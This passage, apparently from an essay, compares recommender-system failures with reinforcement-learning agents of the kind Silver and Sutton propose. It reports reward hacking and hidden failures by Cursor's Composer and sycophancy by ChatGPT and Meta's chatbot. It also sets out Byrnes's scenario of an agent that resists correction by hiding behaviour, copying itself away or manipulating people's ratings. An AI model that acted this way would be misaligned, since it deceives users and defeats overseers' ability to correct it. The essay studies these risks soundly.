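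*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a real agent with this problem. The agent is designed for ADAPT, a trial due to start in autumn 2026, in which 75 people will use it for 36 weeks. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, it decides whether to send an activity suggestion. Its reward comes from a weekly survey about how being active makes people feel, so each rating covers twelve decisions. If too many suggestions make the app seem less useful, the damage may take an extra week to show up in the ratings.

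With monthly ratings, about 52 decisions would share each one, and 36 weeks would produce only eight ratings. Suppose that a user's ratings typically vary by one point from month to month because of work, weather and mood. If the agent tries one plan for four months and another for the next four, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points:

√(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.7

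One plan would have to be about 1.4 points better on a five-point scale for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. A company that tried each plan on 10,000 people could detect a difference of about 0.03 points in a single month.

Users may not give even a monthly rating. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a programme that sent people 1.12 million messages encouraging physical activity over 12 weeks. In one group, people who received the messages walked 6% more than people who didn't. But recipients opened only 13% of the messages and rated about 14% of those they opened, so fewer than 2% of messages produced a rating, which is close to the response rate for Google's surveys.

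So the fourth difference, feedback from one person instead of millions, makes faults harder to detect, but it also has an advantage. Interconnects points out that on a large platform any one user may look like noise. A feed's harm to a small group can disappear in the average, and organized users can bury an opponent's posts by reporting them. Neither can happen if the reward depends only on one user's own feedback.

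Companies will probably start with what they have learned from many users and then adjust it for each one. ADAPT's agent starts with data from an earlier trial and an expert-drawn diagram of how suggestions affect people. If someone skips the survey, the system estimates the answer from other information, including how much they walked. It also treats the skipped survey as a sign that the app has become a burden, which is better than ignoring people who don't answer.

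These choices are sensible, but they rely on the expert judgement that Silver and Sutton wanted agents to outgrow. Steps are also part of the reward in Silver and Sutton's example, whereas ADAPT uses them to help estimate how the user feels.

### One fault that ratings can fix and one they may not

Suppose the fitness agent maximizes this reward:

reward = thousands of steps a day + w × hours of sleep + 0.5 × (70 − resting heart rate)

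The weight w starts at 2, and the user's ratings can change it. The table compares three plans with invented results.

| Plan | Steps a day | Hours of sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward if w = 2 | Reward if w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate walks | 9,000 | 7.5 | 62 | 28 | 58 |
| Late-night walks | 14,000 | 6.5 | 62 | 31 | 57 |
| Hard daily runs | 14,000 | 7.5 | 58 | 35 | 65 |

At first the agent has tried only the two walking plans, and it chooses the late-night walks. The user is tired and gives a rating of two out of five. Compared with the moderate plan, the late walks add 5,000 steps and take away an hour of sleep, so the agent prefers the moderate plan once w is above 5. If the low ratings raise w to 6, the agent switches to the moderate plan, and the correction has worked as Silver and Sutton say it should.

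Then the agent discovers a plan of hard daily runs, which is slowly damaging the user's knee. The plan scores better than moderate walks on steps and heart rate, and the same on sleep. No change to w or the other weights can make the walks score higher, as long as the reward counts more steps and a lower heart rate as good. The reward needs a measure of pain or injury. YouTube had the same problem with flat-earth videos, since no weighting of watch time and satisfaction measured whether a video was true.

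The agent has one advantage over YouTube, because it can ask the user what is wrong. A rating of two out of five doesn't identify the problem, so an automatic process might respond by changing the wrong weight in the reward. If the user says "my knee hurts", the agent learns which measurement is missing. But this works only if the pain starts before a serious injury, which no later change to the reward can undo. The user's ratings also won't reliably reflect harm to other people, such as a downstairs neighbour disturbed by the noise of the workouts.

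The agent could also learn to flatter its user if praise raises the ratings. It may say that a poor week went brilliantly, much as the April 2025 version of ChatGPT flattered people.

Some platform failures, such as publishers writing angrier posts to rank higher, can't recur in this case because publishers and political parties have nothing to gain by influencing the training plan or the step count. But if the agent also chose gyms, running shoes or supplements, sellers would have a reason to find out what it rewards, and some would tailor their product descriptions to it.

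### Does it help if the system understands people?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that recommendation algorithms are much simpler than people imagine. They mostly rely on how similar users engaged with similar posts, and they have no common sense. His example is ads with disgusting pictures of earwax or toenail fungus. If one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the system counts the ad as a success without accounting for everyone who left the page in disgust.

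The predictions aren't very accurate either. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, though the figure is a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan thinks the algorithms are powerful mainly in aggregate, and that many of their bad effects emerge from how algorithms and people respond to each other. He doubts that engineers have much control over these effects. In 2020, for example, Facebook cut the weight on reshares from 30 to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high, which may have given divisive posts a new advantage.

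Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a more alarming account in his book *Human Compatible*, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He argues that the way to maximize clicks is to make people's clicks easier to predict by changing the people, rather than to show them what they like. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm can get more clicks by making people more extreme.

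Suppose someone clicks on 5% of the items they see. Showing them 100 items that they click on only 3% of the time would change their tastes, and afterwards they would click on 8%. Over 10,000 items, they would click about 795 times if the system changed their tastes and 500 times if it didn't. A system that maximizes long-run clicks would therefore change their tastes if it could discover this pattern, while a system that maximizes only the next click never would, because the click rate drops at first.

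Russell acknowledges that the evidence is limited. In his 2023 testimony to the US Senate (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*), he said that the claim rests on theory and simulations, and that the companies' secrecy prevents large experiments. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he called the available data suggestive but "not conclusive". Some of the modelling comes from a Berkeley-led team that included Russell. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, the team also proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that interfere less with how users' preferences would naturally develop.

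The forum post says that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences, but that current systems probably don't. Making people more predictable is hard, and any gain would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing them things they already like. Platforms' published ranking formulas support the claim about current systems. X's 2026 formula predicts responses to one post at a time, so it can't plan changes to anyone's tastes. It can still make people more extreme by accident if extreme posts get immediate clicks.

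Russell's argument therefore fits Silver and Sutton's agents better than it fits most of the platforms he uses as a warning. Their agents would learn over months, accept short-term losses and have some model of how people think. Russell told the World Economic Forum that today's algorithms treat each person as "simply a click history", and that algorithms that modelled people as having minds could manipulate them far more effectively.

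The fifth difference, understanding what the user meant, can make an agent safer or riskier. A language model can infer that someone who wants to be fit doesn't want a ruined knee, which a ranking formula can't do. But this helps only if the agent acts on it, and training may reward it for something else. Cursor's Composer could presumably infer that a broken tool call doesn't finish a task, but it still learned to make broken calls when that earned a higher reward.

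The sixth difference, the range of actions, clearly makes agents riskier. An agent that can write messages, spend money and change settings has many more ways to raise its reward than a recommender, and its designers will have foreseen a smaller share of them.

### Can an agent plan around corrections?

The last difference is who adjusts the reward. At Facebook, staff needed executives' approval to change a weight, and the executives cared about sessions. In Silver and Sutton's design, the user's feedback changes the reward directly, which should be faster and harder for a company to veto. But it also removes staff who might notice problems that the reward leaves out, like those who sensed that something was off about ChatGPT and those who noticed Composer's falling editing rate.

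Silver and Sutton's best argument is that people get by with imperfect goals all the time. A manager who pays staff for each call they answer will soon find them hanging up early, and can switch to paying for solved problems without first having a perfect theory of good service. Still, in a podcast that Steven Byrnes quotes in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Silver says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making the approach safe needs an enormous amount of research.

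Silver and Sutton also note that learning from the physical world takes time. Even a very clever agent can't finish a drug trial overnight. The wait delays feedback, but it also slows the agent, which gives people more time to correct it.

Byrnes, who works on how to align this type of agent, agrees that trial and error works now. Developers train an agent, see what it does, and edit the reward if they don't like the result. He expects this to keep working and making money for quite a while. But he argues that a good enough planner will plan around the developers' edits as it would any other obstacle. If an agent expects its developers to change its reward when they see a certain behaviour, it can hide the behaviour or copy itself somewhere they can't reach.

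Suppose an agent expects a total reward of 100 if its current reward weights stay in place. If the user's next rating changes those weights, the agent will act differently and get only 60 as measured by the old ones. An agent that cares only about the old weights would give up as much as 40 in reward to prevent the change. One could instead make the user's feedback the agent's overall objective, as Silver and Sutton suggest in their footnote. The agent then has no reason to protect the old weights, but it has a reason to control the feedback. Byrnes argues that it could score well by forcing people to give better ratings, or by altering people so that they do.

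He makes the same point about grounded signals. An agent rewarded for steps counted by a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Adjusting the weights on the signals wouldn't help if every available combination led a powerful agent to do something dangerous. He calls the set of rewards that a hundred adjustable weights could produce "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

Byrnes also explains why the comparison with people may fail. Staff rarely sabotage a manager who is about to change their targets, partly because most people care about others and about following norms. He thinks today's chatbots pick up some of this concern from human text, but that agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from rewards would not. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would make agents care about these things.

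The argument is strongest for agents that plan far ahead and can act freely. It applies only weakly to ADAPT's agent, which could do nothing worse than send an unwelcome message. Byrnes accepts that short-term rewards would reduce the danger, but using them would also mean giving up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. His claim that every combination of signals is dangerous also depends on how capable the agent is, and he doesn't say at what level of capability trial and error would stop working.

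Evidence from recommender systems can't settle this disagreement. No platform's algorithm is known to have resisted an edit, and bad weights lasted because people kept them. We should expect a long run of successful corrections to weak systems if Silver and Sutton are right, but also if Byrnes is right and the dangerous systems don't exist yet.

### Conditional predictions

The record does support some predictions about agents, as long as each one states its conditions.

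| Prediction | Basis in the record | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| If users can judge the results within hours, companies will fix most faults that users notice within weeks. | Cursor found and closed two loopholes in Composer's reward. | Such faults often last for months despite complaints. |
| If the reward omits something that users can't easily notice, changing the existing weights won't restore it. | YouTube needed human evaluators to deal with misinformation. | Independent checks show the omitted quality recovering after changes to the weights alone. |
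| If users' ratings become a large part of the reward, agents will learn to please people without helping them more. | Meta's chatbot earned more hearts as its helpfulness score fell. | Ratings and independently measured results keep rising together as the weight on ratings grows. |
| If a company judges its agents by return visits, it will weaken corrections that reduce use. | Facebook chose the milder demotion of "bad for the world" posts. | Companies repeatedly keep corrections that permanently lower return visits. |
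| If agents choose what people buy, sellers will adapt to them, and tests on individual users will miss the effect. | Publishers and parties changed their posts to suit Facebook's formula. | Product descriptions change no faster in markets where agents do much of the buying. |
| If agents can influence which of their failures count, some will learn to hide failures. | Composer's broken calls kept likely failures out of its training data. | In controlled tests, increasingly capable agents leave their failures visible even when hiding them would pay. |

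The fourth prediction is probably the safest, because it depends more on companies' incentives than on the technology. The last is the least certain. Composer didn't need to plan its broken calls, because training reinforced them. The case therefore shows that an agent can escape a penalty, but not that it would foresee a correction and prevent it.

ADAPT may provide some early evidence on the third prediction, because its agent is rewarded for how people feel and the trial also records how much they walk. If people feel better about exercise but their activity stays the same, the agent will have increased its reward without making them more active. The trial has just 75 users, and its agent can only send suggestions, so a good result would be weak evidence about agents that can act more freely.
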